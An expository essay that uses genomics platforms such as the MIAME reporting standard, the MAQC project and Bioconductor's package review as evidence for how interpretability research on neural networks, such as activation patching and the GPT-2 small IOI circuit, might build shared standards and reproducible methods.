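# Building interpretability as a field: evidence from shared analysis platforms in genomics

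## Genomic analysis and interpretability research: the background

Genomics is the study of all of an organism's DNA and how its cells use it. Interpretability research explains the behaviour of a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, by what happens inside it. The subjects have little in common, but the daily work is similar. A researcher starts with far more numbers than anyone can read, runs software over them, and ends with a short list of parts (genes in one field, network components in the other) that seem to matter for something. Genomics researchers have worked this way at scale since about 2000, and much of their work runs on shared platforms, which are software, data or computing that someone maintains for a whole research community, with rules for using it and adding to it. Interpretability researchers are only now building their own platforms, so the record in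 genomics is imperfect evidence about which arrangements are worth copying.

### From a tissue sample to a list of genes

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell can copy into a related molecule, RNA, usually as a step towards making a protein. A gene's expression is the amount of RNA it yields, and a gene with high expression is loosely called active. Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same DNA, so much of the difference between a tumour and healthy tissue, or between a neuron and a liver cell, lies in which genes are active.

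The usual way to measure expression is RNA sequencing, or RNA-seq. *From bench to bytes* (Dawadi, Pokharel and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure for beginners. Laboratory staff extract RNA from a sample, convert it into more stable DNA copies and feed the copies into a sequencing machine, which outputs millions of short strings of letters called reads. A standard comparison of expression needs roughly 20 to 30 million reads per sample. Some reads contain errors or leftover laboratory material. Software trims the bad stretches, finds where each read belongs in the genome, counts the reads that fall on each gene, adjusts the counts so that samples are comparable, and tests which genes differ between groups of samples. A fixed sequence of steps like this is called a pipeline.

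The software places each read by comparing it with the reference genome, a standard DNA sequence for the species with notes on where the genes are. According to the review *Beyond single references*, about 70% of GRCh38, the human reference genome released in 2013, comes from a single person.

The same tools can look for differences in DNA instead of active genes. The laboratory sequences a person's DNA, and the software lists the variants, which are the places where the reads differ from the reference. The count depends partly on the reference. *T2T-CHM13 improves read mapping and detection of clinically relevant genetic variation*, a study of Swedish genomes, found an average of 4,939,144 variants per person against GRCh37, the reference from 2009, and 4,868,620 in the same people against the newer T2T-CHM13.

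The analysis involves many choices like this, and many users make them unknowingly by leaving a program on its default settings. Normalisation, the adjustment of counts, shows how much one choice can affect the result. Suppose two samples each yield 20 million reads, and a gene of interest gets 200 reads in one sample and 100 in the other. The simplest method divides by the total and reports 10 and 5 reads per million, which suggests that the gene's activity halved. The same numbers could arise if another gene became much more active in the second sample and took up half of all the reads, leaving fewer for every other gene. DESeq2, a popular program for finding changed genes, corrects for this by comparing every gene with its average level across the samples and using the median of those ratios to rescale each sample. In the example, nearly every gene's count has halved, so the median ratio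 reflects the drop and rescaling removes the false change. This method assumes that most genes have not really changed, and Dawadi and colleagues warn that the result can mislead when many have.

In *How tool combinations in different pipeline versions affect the outcome*, Wessels Perelo, Gabernet and colleagues (2024) tested how much such choices change the final list of genes by running five settings of one widely used RNA-seq pipeline on the same data. In their human dataset, 24,768 genes were flagged as changed by at least one setting, and 84.7% of these were flagged by all five. The genes on which the settings disagreed tended to have few reads. This is fairly reassuring, though agreement was probably easier to reach because the samples compared (a mix of cell lines and brain tissue) were extremely different.

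The choice of analysis tools affects results more when the samples are similar. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A real-world multi-center RNA-seq benchmarking study*, sent identical sets of RNA samples to 45 laboratories. Some of the RNA came from cell lines grown from two parents and their identical twin daughters, chosen because the differences between them are small, as differences between stages of a disease often are. The team then ran many combinations of analysis tools on the best of the data. For the family's samples, the analysis steps accounted for 75.1% of the variation in measured expression, with normalisation the largest single source, and real biological differences accounted for 5.6%. For the other samples, from cell lines and brain tissue, the figures were 34.0% and 56.7%. Using ratios between samples instead of absolute levels reduced the share of variation due to analysis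 to 28.4% for the family's samples.

A wrong choice of reference genome can also go unnoticed. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Genome Choice Shapes RNA-Seq Quantification and Downstream Interpretation*, aligned the same reads from Chinese breast cancer patients to three reference genomes, then looked for genes that distinguished patients whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes from those whose cancer had not. DESeq2 produced lists of 86, 90 and 94 genes, with 65 common to all three. Classifiers built from the three lists did about equally well on patients held out for testing, so their accuracy could not show which list was closer to the truth.

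### One behaviour inside GPT-2 small

Developers design the process that trains a neural network, but nobody writes the rules by which the network turns input into output. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers mostly do not understand the mechanisms that training produces. A researcher with access to the model can record all of its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. Unlike sequencing reads, activations carry no measurement noise. The researcher can also overwrite an activation and observe the effect, but it is still difficult to work out what the activations do.

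"Mechanistic" interpretability is the attempt to find the causal steps in a model's computation. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) identify four meanings of the term in use. This is the narrowest, and the broadest covers the whole interpretability field.

The field's standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, a language model that is tiny by present standards, on a task it named indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. A language model gives every possible next word a raw score, or logit, and the logit difference is Mary's score minus John's. Over 100,000 such sentences, the average difference was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name,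 and the right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Measured performance depends on the scoring method, though. The model gave the right name an average probability of only 49%, since other words compete too. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), one of many later works to reuse the task, put the model's accuracy at 79.7%.

Which parts of the network produce the right name? The basic tool for finding out is activation patching. In the form that Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe, it takes three runs of the model:

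1. **Clean run.** The researcher feeds in the sentence above and saves the activations. The model favours "Mary".
2. **Corrupted run.** The researcher changes one word, so that the sentence reads "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to". The model now favours "John".
3. **Patched run.** The researcher feeds in the corrupted sentence again, but overwrites the activation of one component with the value saved from the clean run. The rest of the network computes as usual.

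If the patched model swings back towards "Mary", that component carries information that matters for the choice. With LD for the logit difference, Mary's score minus John's, the size of the swing is

$$\text{score} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. For example, if LD were 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and −1.5 in the patched run, the score would be 1.5/6, or 0.25. The researcher then repeats the patched run for each component of interest. In GPT-2 small, these are usually the 144 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text.

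Activations can also be patched the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Restoring a behaviour shows that an activation was sufficient in that setting, while breaking it shows that the activation was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why the two results can differ. Suppose the behaviour needs both component A and component B. Restoring A alone does not recover it, because B is still corrupted, but breaking either one ruins the output. If either component is enough on its own, restoring one recovers the behaviour, and breaking one does no visible harm.

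The choice of corrupted sentence also matters, because patching can only trace the difference between the two inputs. Swapping the names' roles, as above, finds the components that track who is giving, but not those that only register that a name should come next. Some researchers add random noise to the key words instead of using a second sentence. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with word swaps on IOI and found that they picked out different sets of heads. On a test of factual recall in a larger model, the peak effect was two to five times higher with noise. For an interpretability researcher, choosing a corruption method is much like a biologist's choice of normalisation method.

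### Circuits and sparse autoencoders

To explain how the important heads work together, Wang and colleagues then assembled them into a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that they hypothesise carries out the behaviour. The circuit has 26 attention heads, and its core works in three steps. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Others pass that information forward in a way that steers attention away from "John". The last group, the name movers, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

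To test the circuit, they replaced the activity of every head outside it with an average value that carried no information about the names. The circuit alone kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, which counts as high faithfulness, meaning that it closely reproduces what the full model does. They also used the explanation to make a prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, it should choose the wrong name more often when a sentence repeats both. On such sentences, the share of wrong names rose from 0.7% to about 23%. They concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

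Disabling all the name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads that had been idle took over their role. A deliberate search also found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit and the full model behave very differently. The circuit therefore explains much of the behaviour well but is incomplete, and it is hard to say which components a complete account should include.

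Heads may also be the wrong unit. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, so a label for one of them tends to be partly false. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find better units. It is a small separate network that converts a list of activations into a much larger set of "features", almost all of which are zero for any given input, and then rebuilds the original activations as closely as it can from the few active features. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature and try to name it, for example "a repeated first name", but the name is a guess based on correlation. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that SAEs rest on assumptions about how networks store information, and that checking whether a feature plays a causal part still requires resource-intensive interventions.

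### Agreement, repetition and cumulative work

Both fields therefore need a way to measure how well two lists agree. A common measure is the Jaccard index, which is the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If one list has 10 genes, another has 8, and 6 appear on both, there are 12 different genes and the index is 6/12, or 0.5. The index ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists.

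The number of shared results can overstate how well two analyses agree. Zhang and colleagues also searched their patients' reads for gene fusions, places where two genes have joined, and found 302 with GRCh38 and 257 with a reference from an East Asian individual. The two lists shared 65 of the 494 distinct fusions, which gives an index of 0.13. The index works just as well on two sets of attention heads. It measures only agreement, so two analyses that share a mistake will score well.

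The US National Academies tried to standardize the terms "reproduce" and "replicate" in *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). The report defines reproducing a result as getting consistent results from the same data and code, and replicating it as getting consistent results on the same question from newly collected data. Some authors had used the words the other way round. *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (2018), for example, quotes a philosopher who used "replicability" to mean doing the same experiment again. The Academies' definitions are now more common, but interpretability needs a small extension. Gathering new data is often trivial in interpretability and the real test is a change of method, so replication covers new data, new code or new methods. Rerunning the published IOI code on GPT-2 small is a reproduction, while looking for the circuit again with a different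 kind of corruption is a replication. A reproduction can succeed even if the claim is false, because the same code will repeat the same error.

Repetition of either sort helps make a science cumulative, because later researchers can rely on earlier work, compare their results with it and correct it. Publication alone does not make this possible. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third group eventually showed that both were partly right, and that differences in method had made their results impossible to compare. Until then, nobody could safely build on either study. Lan and colleagues want community guidelines to prevent such cases. One precedent they cite is a genomics reporting standard for microarrays, an older instrument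 for measuring gene expression.

Whether genomics is a good precedent depends on what its standards and platforms actually did, and that varied a great deal. Five questions make the cases comparable:

- **What did the community standardise?** A file format, a reporting checklist, a program and a test dataset constrain researchers in very different ways.
- **Who decided?** It may have been a committee, a funder, a journal, or a few programmers whose tool caught on.
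- **How did the practice spread?** Journals can require a practice, but a good tutorial or a convenient default may do more.
- **Which early choices persisted?** Some last because they are good. Others last through lock-in, because switching is costly. Wessels Perelo and colleagues, for instance, advise laboratories with a long series of analyses to stay with the pipeline version they began with, or to run old and new side by side for a while. That is sensible for each laboratory, and it also keeps old methods in use.
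- **What happened to rigor?** Wide use of a tool is not evidence of it. The evidence to look for is whether errors became rarer or easier to catch, and whether results held up when someone else repeated the work.

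## Microarrays: what a reporting standard did and did not fix

Before sequencing became cheap, most large studies of gene expression used microarrays. A microarray is a slide or chip with thousands of spots, each holding many copies of a known stretch of DNA from one gene. Researchers copy the RNA in a sample, label the copies with fluorescent dye and wash them over the array. The copies stick to the spots they match, so a gene with high expression gives a bright spot. A scanner photographs the array, and software converts the brightness of each spot into a number.

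That number has no natural unit. It depends on the dye, the scanner, the DNA in the spot and how much dye sticks where it shouldn't. Many laboratories therefore put two samples on one array, one labelled red and the other green, and used the ratio of their brightnesses. Brazma, Hingamp and colleagues (2001), in *Minimum information about a microarray experiment (MIAME)*, pointed out that authors commonly reported only these ratios. Readers couldn't tell whether a ratio of 2 came from brightnesses of 20,000 and 10,000 or from 40 and 20, which might be noise. Laboratories also used different reference samples, file formats and normalisation methods. If they released their data at all, they typically put it on their own websites.

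When researchers compared results, the agreement was sometimes very poor. Shi, Jones and colleagues (2008) collected several examples in *The balance of reproducibility, sensitivity, and specificity*. One group ran identical RNA on three commercial makes of array and found only four genes that appeared changed on all three. Two other groups looked for genes characteristic of stem cells, using the same make of array and similar study designs. Each listed about 200 genes, but only six were on both lists, a Jaccard index of about 0.015. The disagreements could have come from the arrays, the laboratory work or the analysis, and it was hard to tell which from what people published.

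### What MIAME required

In the same article, Brazma and colleagues proposed a remedy called MIAME, a list of the minimum information that a microarray paper should report. The 24 authors came from universities, research institutes and a couple of companies. They belonged to the Microarray Gene Expression Database group (MGED), a grass-roots body that had no dedicated funding and was not run by a journal, funder or regulator. The idea came out of a meeting at the European Bioinformatics Institute in November 1999, and MGED approved version 1.0 at Stanford in May 2001.

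MIAME has six parts:

1. **Experimental design:** the conditions compared, the replicates, and which sample went on which array.
2. **Array design:** what each spot contains.
3. **Samples:** the organism and cell type, any treatment, and how the laboratory extracted and labelled the RNA.
4. **Hybridizations:** the conditions in which the labelled sample met the array, such as time, temperature and washing.
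5. **Measurements:** the scanned images, the full output of the image software, and the final table of expression values.
6. **Normalization controls:** how the authors adjusted the values, and which spots served as controls.

A majority of the group wanted authors to provide the images, because the software that reads an image can affect the conclusions, but a considerable minority did not. The files were large, and nobody had settled who should store them. Version 1.0 required images, but the requirement did not last. MGED later became the FGED Society, and the summary on its website requires raw data in formats such as CEL and GPR, which hold measured intensities instead of images.

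The standard also let array manufacturers keep the exact DNA sequence of a spot secret and disclose only the longer sequence from which they had derived it. Brazma and colleagues admitted that this was not ideal, because the exact sequence can affect the results.

MIAME did not prescribe how to analyse data. The group thought that imposing a make of array, a program or a statistical method would be counterproductive because the technology was changing fast. A laboratory could normalise its data however it liked, as long as it described what it had done. The group also called MIAME an informal specification for cooperative researchers, "not designed to close all possible loopholes". That was reasonable for a voluntary proposal, but journals soon made MIAME compulsory.

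### Journals, archives and compliance

In September 2002 MGED published *An Open Letter to the Scientific Journals*, which urged editors to apply MIAME when deciding what to publish. It came with a short checklist, which had been the most common request. Authors could comply by putting the information on a supplementary website. The letter left editors and reviewers to judge whether a paper's conclusions were valid.

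Journals adopted the standard quickly, but their requirements differed. According to the review *How Can Microarrays Unlock Asthma?*, the Nature journals adopted MIAME in 2002 and required authors to deposit their data in a public archive. *On the MIAME Standards and Central Repositories of Microarray Data* (Oliver, 2003) announced that the journal *Comparative and Functional Genomics* would also make MIAME mandatory, except for papers that used an array only to pick out one or a few genes for closer study. The journal was also less strict about archives.

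By 2004 most major journals required MIAME, but *Submission of Microarray Data to Public Repositories* (Ball, Brazma and colleagues, 2004), written on MGED's behalf, reported that much of the data was still on authors' websites in assorted formats. MGED now wanted journals to require an accession number, the identifier that an archive issues for a deposited dataset. It had not asked for this in 2001 because the archives were new and submission was a considerable burden, but better data-entry tools had since made submission easier. An editor can check an accession number in seconds, but the check confirms only that the authors deposited something.

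Many authors did not make their data public at all. *Prevalence and Patterns of Microarray Data Sharing*, a hand-checked survey of 100 papers, found that 30% of investigators shared their full datasets. In *Who Shares?*, Piwowar (2011) automated the search, checking 11,603 articles from 2000 to 2009 for linked datasets in the two main archives, the Gene Expression Omnibus in the United States and ArrayExpress in Europe. The share of articles with a linked dataset rose from under 5% in 2001 to between 30% and 35% in 2007–2009. Her method missed roughly a quarter of public datasets, so she estimated that about 45% of recent studies had public data, several years after most major journals had adopted MIAME.

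Piwowar found more data sharing in journals with stronger policies. The policies may have increased sharing, but the finding doesn't prove it, because authors who are happy to share may also be more willing to submit to strict journals. Authors who had shared or reused data before were more likely to share again. Studies of cancer and of human subjects were the least likely to have public data, possibly in part because of patient privacy.

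### Eighteen analyses, repeated

A deposited dataset is useful for checking a paper only if someone else can reproduce the published result from it. In *Repeatability of published microarray gene expression analyses*, Ioannidis and colleagues (2009) tested this with four teams of analysts and 18 articles that had used microarrays to profile gene expression, all published in *Nature Genetics* in 2005 and 2006. This was a favourable sample, since *Nature Genetics* had published MIAME itself and the Nature journals had required it since 2002. For each article, two teams independently tried to reproduce one table or figure, using the article's data and the methods it described.

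The teams reproduced two of the 18 analyses in principle and six partially or with some discrepancies. They could not reproduce the other ten, and Ioannidis and colleagues gave unavailable data as the main reason. Discrepancies usually arose from incomplete annotation of the data or an incomplete description of how it was processed and analysed.

Nobody could test many of the ten findings, so the study does not show that they were false. It had no comparison group from before MIAME, so it cannot show whether the standard helped, and its sample was small, with 18 papers from one journal. But it is strong evidence that a leading journal could have a compulsory rule and still publish papers that broke it.

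Ioannidis and colleagues recommended that authors publish an explicit record of the analysis as well as the MIAME information. MIAME already covered data processing, but a prose description can satisfy a checklist and still be too vague to follow. For example, "We removed weak spots and normalised the data" leaves out the threshold for "weak", the normalisation method and the software version. A script includes the threshold and the method, and may include the version. Researchers could already write such scripts with Bioconductor, a software collection that began with microarray analysis.

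A later review, *Reuse of public genome-wide gene expression data*, attributed poor reproducibility mostly to insufficient annotation and only sometimes to missing data. Data deposition may have improved by then, leaving annotation as the larger problem, though the review and the 2009 test are not directly comparable. The review recommended stricter enforcement of MIAME and easier tools for annotating experiments.

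### Measuring agreement directly

The MicroArray Quality Control project (MAQC), led by Leming Shi of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), set out to measure whether two laboratories get the same result from the same sample, which even perfect reporting would not show. The Scientist's *In search of microarray standards* traces the project to a series of highly critical papers about the reliability of microarrays. Array manufacturers took part alongside regulators and academics.

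The organisers prepared large batches of two RNA samples, one from a mix of human cell lines and the other from brain tissue, and combined them in ratios of 3:1 and 1:3 to make two more. For each of five commercial makes of array, three laboratories measured every sample five times, following standardised procedures. The five makes had 12,091 genes in common. For 906 of these, the project also had measurements from TaqMan, a separate technique that many researchers used as the standard for checking arrays.

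The agreement depended heavily on how the analyst chose the genes. Shi and colleagues compared two ways of ranking them. One was fold change, which is how many times higher a gene's expression is in one sample than in the other. The other was the P value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the gene's expression had not really changed. When two laboratories used the same make of array and ranked genes by fold change, their lists overlapped by nearly 90% for most makes, even with only 20 genes per list. When they ranked by P value, the overlap was 20–40% for lists of up to 100 genes. (For lists of equal length, an overlap of 90% is a Jaccard index of about 0.82, and 30% is about 0.18.) Ranking by fold change gave an overlap of about 70–85% between different makes and 80–85% between arrays and TaqMan.

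The reason lies in the t-statistic, from which the P values came:

$$t = \frac{\bar{X}_B - \bar{X}_A}{\sqrt{S^2/n_B + S^2/n_A}}$$

The numerator is the difference in average log expression between samples B and A, which is the logarithm of the fold change. The denominator estimates the noise, where $S^2$ is the variance between repeated measurements and $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of measurements. With only five measurements per sample, the noise estimate is unreliable. Shi and colleagues worked through the example of a gene with a true fourfold change and a typical amount of noise. If many laboratories repeated the experiment, most would measure a fold change between 3.5 and 4.5, but their values of $t$ would run from about 9 to 37, and their P values from about 1 in 100,000 down to 3 in 10 billion. Every laboratory would correctly conclude that the gene had changed, but the gene might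 be near the top of one laboratory's list and far down another's.

Much of the earlier alarm may therefore have come from how researchers made their gene lists. The studies with tiny overlaps had ranked genes by P value. When Shi's group reanalysed the data behind the four-gene result, ranking by fold change markedly improved agreement. The MAQC group recommended fold-change ranking, with a loose P-value cutoff to remove some noise.

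Several statisticians objected. Chen, Hsueh and colleagues reanalysed the MAQC data in *Reproducibility of microarray data* (2007) and called the project's analysis inadequate. Some of them worked at the same FDA research centre as Shi. They argued mainly that overlap between gene lists does not measure accuracy. They compared the top 100 genes from two makes of array and found 14 in common when ranked by P value and 64 when ranked by fold change. With either ranking, the genes that appeared on only one list had also really changed. An analyst could get 100% overlap just by selecting every gene. If a drug had no effect, every gene selected by fold change with a loose cutoff would be a false positive, which matters a good deal to a drug regulator.

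In simulations where most real differences were small, Shi and colleagues found that fold change alone produced many false positives and that adding a P-value cutoff greatly reduced them. Their rule worked well for getting lists that agree, but whether it gives the right list depends on how harmful a false positive is compared with a missed gene.

The choice of samples is a more serious limitation. Brain tissue and cell lines differ in thousands of genes, often by large amounts, and Chen and colleagues noted that this wide range helps produce high correlations. They found inconsistent patterns across the five makes in 30% of genes, although their test was sensitive enough to pick up small inconsistencies. Shi and colleagues reported much lower overlap for the two mixtures, which differ at most threefold. The 45-laboratory RNA-seq study in the previous section had the same problem with similar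 samples. *Randomization in Laboratory Procedure Is Key to Obtaining Reproducible Microarray Results* adds that the reassuring comparisons of arrays had relied on the best-performing laboratories or on small sets of top-ranked genes, so an ordinary laboratory looking for subtle differences could expect worse agreement.

### Disclosure without checking

MIAME changed what researchers expected of one another. In *Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment (MIAME)*, Brazma (2009) reported that most scientific journals required it, that the major archives supported it and that it had become a model for standards in many other technologies. In *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis*, Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues (2022) credit MIAME with raising reporting standards but note that comparable standards for computational analysis have not caught on.

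In the dispute over gene rankings, Shi's group could trace an alarming result to the ranking method, and Chen and colleagues could challenge MAQC, because both groups had the original measurements. But both reanalyses happened because someone cared enough to do the work. For an ordinary paper, a referee could tick the checklist without opening the data, so errors that the data would reveal could go unnoticed.

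Lan and colleagues cite MIAME as their genomics precedent and describe it as specifying what experiments need in order to be interpretable, reproducible and comparable. That was the aim, but the 2009 test suggests that MIAME fell well short of it in practice. Lan and colleagues do warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigor.

Checking results should be easier in interpretability than it was for microarrays, at least for models that anyone can download. A study of GPT-2 small doesn't use up scarce tissue or involve patients whose privacy must be protected, and a reviewer can often rerun the whole experiment from a script. For activation patching, the equivalent of a MIAME record would include the exact clean and corrupted sentences, the components patched and the formula for the score. The code that produced a paper's figures would contain nearly all of this, and a journal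 could run it before accepting the paper.

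## Bioconductor: a software collection with entry review and scheduled releases

While MGED was promoting its reporting rules, another group of researchers was building Bioconductor to make the analysis itself easier to share. Bioconductor is a free collection of packages for R, a programming language for statistics. Each package bundles functions, documentation and often some example data. According to *Bioconductor* (Carey, 2025), the collection began in 2002 with 15 packages for analysing microarrays and has grown to about 3,000 from more than 1,000 developers. The April 2026 release had 2,418 software packages (Bioconductor, 2026), including DESeq2. Most of the other packages hold data, such as lists that match each spot on an array to its gene.

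The founders complained that researchers wrote code to answer one question about one dataset, and that anyone who wanted to do a similar analysis had to start again. Gentleman, Carey and colleagues (2004) observed in *Bioconductor* that publishing data was becoming normal, but major papers in the most prestigious journals still gave sketchy or indecipherable accounts of their computing. They wanted every published analysis to come with its data and with source code that would run on other people's machines. This went further than MIAME, which accepted a description in prose.

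Most of Bioconductor's rules set conditions for software entering its own collection. It could not make authors publish their code, because it was not a journal.

### One package, from submission to removal

Before submitting a package to Bioconductor, a developer should check whether an existing package already does the same job. *Eleven quick tips for writing a Bioconductor package* (Soneson, Shepherd and colleagues, 2025) advises developers who find a similar package to contact its maintainers about combining the two. A new package also needs an open-source licence and a name not already used in Bioconductor or in CRAN, the main general archive of R packages.

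She submits the package on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code, and promises to maintain it long term. An automated system then builds the package and runs standard checks. Human review typically starts only once these produce no errors or warnings. Developers used to have trouble reproducing the check results on their own machines. Bioconductor's *New Package Submission Process* (2026) announced that the project moved the checks in June 2026 to R-universe, a public build service that developers can also use before they submit.

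The reviewer is either a Bioconductor core team member or a trained volunteer who already has a package in the collection. An average review takes 30 to 90 minutes, according to Bioconductor's *Review Expectations*. The reviewer and the submitter discuss changes in a public thread that any GitHub user can join. The discussion has been open since 2016, when Obenchain's *New Package Submission Process* invited "technical and scientific input" from the whole community. Soneson and colleagues estimate that most submissions take no more than a few months.

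After acceptance, a package enters the development branch, where developers can change their packages freely. It joins the stable branch at the next six-monthly release. The build system keeps testing it in both branches. If a change in someone else's package breaks it, the failure appears in a public report and its developer has to deal with it.

Suppose she changes jobs and her old email address stops working. Carey admitted in 2025 that the project had no established way to identify unmaintained packages. The following year Bioconductor (2026) introduced a yearly email that tests whether maintainers are reachable and asks them to accept its current policies. Under Bioconductor's *Package End of Life Policy*, if her package stays broken and she doesn't respond, she gets a final two weeks' notice before the core team marks it as deprecated. Users then see a warning when they load it. She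 or a volunteer who adopts the package has about six months to fix it. Otherwise the team removes it from the current collection, although old releases still include it. It can normally return only through a new review.

Many packages lose their maintainers. *List of Deprecated Packages for Bioc3.18* (Kern, 2023), a provisional list of packages facing removal, includes five whose maintainers had asked to retire them and more than 20 whose maintainers had not responded. The core team can't easily take over all of these, and it has itself advertised for someone to take on VariantAnnotation, a package for interpreting DNA variants.

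### What reviewers check

Bioconductor's *Package Review Checklist* has dozens of items, nearly all about code, documentation and how well the package works with other packages. For example, functions should reject invalid inputs, and automated tests should cover a large part of what the package does. Some items are minor, such as using "<-" rather than "=" to assign values, although R allows both. Every function that users can call needs a manual page with an example that runs. The package also needs a vignette, a longer tutorial that demonstrates its main uses and compares it with similar packages.

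No item in the review covers whether the statistical method is valid. A reviewer or any statistician reading the public thread may raise the question, but nobody has to. Su, Carey and colleagues (2019) accurately call the process a "technical review" in *BiocPkgTools*.

The automated tests don't settle the question either. Soneson and colleagues recommend testing that functions return the expected results, but the developer writes the tests and decides which results to expect. If the statistician's formula underestimates the noise between samples, her package will report too many changed genes, but it could still pass all its tests and its vignette could run without errors.

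A reviewer could hardly do much more in an hour and a half. Validating a method for finding changed genes requires running it on data where the right answer is known, with various sample sizes and levels of noise, and that can be a research paper in itself. rOpenSci, the organisation behind R-universe, also reviews R packages, and its process for statistical software is stricter. Under its *Guide for Reviewers*, reviewers assess such software against written standards before they begin a general review.

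Acceptance into Bioconductor is therefore good evidence that a package installs, runs and has usable instructions, but weak evidence that its results are right. A similar review of interpretability software would have the same limitation. For example, an activation patching library could pass every check even if its default method of corrupting sentences were poorly chosen.

Even this limited review takes up scarce time. At a December 2025 meeting, Laurent Gatto raised the burden of reviewing new packages that only combine functions from existing ones (Bioconductor, 2025). AI tools may add to the load by making packages easier to write. In July 2026, the project's Technical Advisory Board discussed contingency plans for a "deluge" (Bioconductor, *Bioc Technical Advisory Board Minutes*, 2026). The board planned to discuss using AI for preliminary review in August but did not get to it.

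### Four engineering commitments and where they fail

Carey credits Bioconductor's ability to adapt to four commitments it has kept since version 1.0, and he openly discusses the problems with them.

The release calendar is meant to give analysts stability without holding up developers. For six months the stable branch gets only critical bug fixes and minor adaptations, so a program shouldn't behave differently halfway through a project. Old releases remain available, so researchers can rerun an old analysis with the software of the time. But Bioconductor freezes each release permanently when the next one comes out, so bugs discovered later are never fixed in it. This is the right policy for reproduction, since getting the same result may require the same bug, but a laboratory that stays on an old release to keep its results consistent will be running new analyses on software with known bugs.

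Bioconductor also restricts dependencies, the other packages that a package needs to work. They must be in Bioconductor or CRAN so that the build system can find and install them. But CRAN has no common release schedule and doesn't limit how developers may change their packages' features, so one unexpected change there can break many Bioconductor packages at once. Dependencies can also become unavailable. In *List of Deprecated Packages for Bioc3.21*, Revilla (2025) pointed out two packages in the current stable release that were failing checks for this reason. Bioconductor now also allows dependencies written in Python, and Carey concedes that the rules for these are not fully worked out.

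Bioconductor aims for its packages to run on Linux, Windows and macOS, and on several kinds of processor, so that researchers with different computers can use the same tools. This is expensive for the core team, which has to build and test thousands of packages on each system. By October 2025 the project's Windows builds had stopped working, which Bioconductor's minutes (2025) linked to that autumn's US government shutdown. The project still had no daily Windows builds of its own the following April. R-universe has since taken over building the Windows and macOS versions. rOpenSci's *Collaborating between Bioconductor and R-universe on Development of Common Infrastructure* (2026) describes maintaining the old, custom-made systems as costly and unsustainable.

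The remaining commitment is to keep the code in the documentation working. The build system runs the code in every manual example and vignette (tutorial), about once a day for the development branch and twice a week for the stable one. If an update makes a vignette's instructions obsolete, the vignette fails and the maintainer finds out. Vignettes typically use several packages, so running them also tests whether those packages still work together.

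Su and colleagues published a snapshot of the check results for version 3.9, from 2019. Of 5,155 checks of packages on different operating systems, 81% passed cleanly, 16% produced warnings and 1% produced errors, while the rest timed out or did not run. The checks flagged hundreds of problems that users might otherwise have found themselves.

But a package with a few token tests can get the same clean result as one with thorough tests, because, as Carey acknowledges, the project handles test coverage and rigor informally. He also calls the lack of information about how packages are actually used a key deficiency. Downloads and citations show that a package is popular, but not which functions people run, where those functions are slow or whether they contain bugs.

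### Shared data classes

An RNA-seq experiment yields a table of counts, with a row for each gene and a column for each sample, and a separate list describing the samples. If an analyst deletes the third sample from the table but not from the list, every later column gets the wrong label, and some tumours may be labelled as healthy tissue. SummarizedExperiment, Bioconductor's standard container for such data, prevents this by holding the table and the list in one object, so that removing a sample removes both its column and its description.

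SummarizedExperiment is a class, a definition of what an object must contain and what a program can do with it. Bioconductor's original class for microarray data was exprSet, which Gentleman and colleagues explained as a kind of contract. A program can look up the expression of a given gene in a given sample in an exprSet and get a number back, whatever the make of array and however a computer stores the data. The benefit grows with the size of the collection. Connecting 10 data sources directly to 10 analysis methods might take 100 converters. With a shared class, developers need 20 pieces of code, 10 to put data into the class and 10 to take it out.

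This only works if nearly everyone uses the same classes, so Bioconductor requires packages to use the standard classes wherever they apply, or extend them. Our statistician can do this easily because her method takes an ordinary table of counts. A method that needs something the classes can't hold takes more work. For example, GraphExperiment, a package new in April 2026, stores networks of related genes. It extends SingleCellExperiment, the standard class for measurements of individual cells, so that existing packages can still read the rest of the data.

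Other developers have already built their software around a different format, such as that of Seurat, a popular toolkit for single-cell data developed outside these rules. Under the review checklist, a package that accepts Seurat objects should also work directly with the Bioconductor equivalent, and most of its documentation should demonstrate the Bioconductor version. Soneson and colleagues recommend choosing a class early to avoid extensive rewriting. Developers who find this too much trouble can publish on CRAN or GitHub, but they lose the easy connection to Bioconductor packages.

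New users learn the classes from the project's courses and documentation. *Learning and teaching biological data science in the Bioconductor community* (Drnevich, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes lessons that had reached over 300 participants, and recommends that experienced R users begin with the core classes. People who don't write R can run some of the packages through Galaxy, a web platform.

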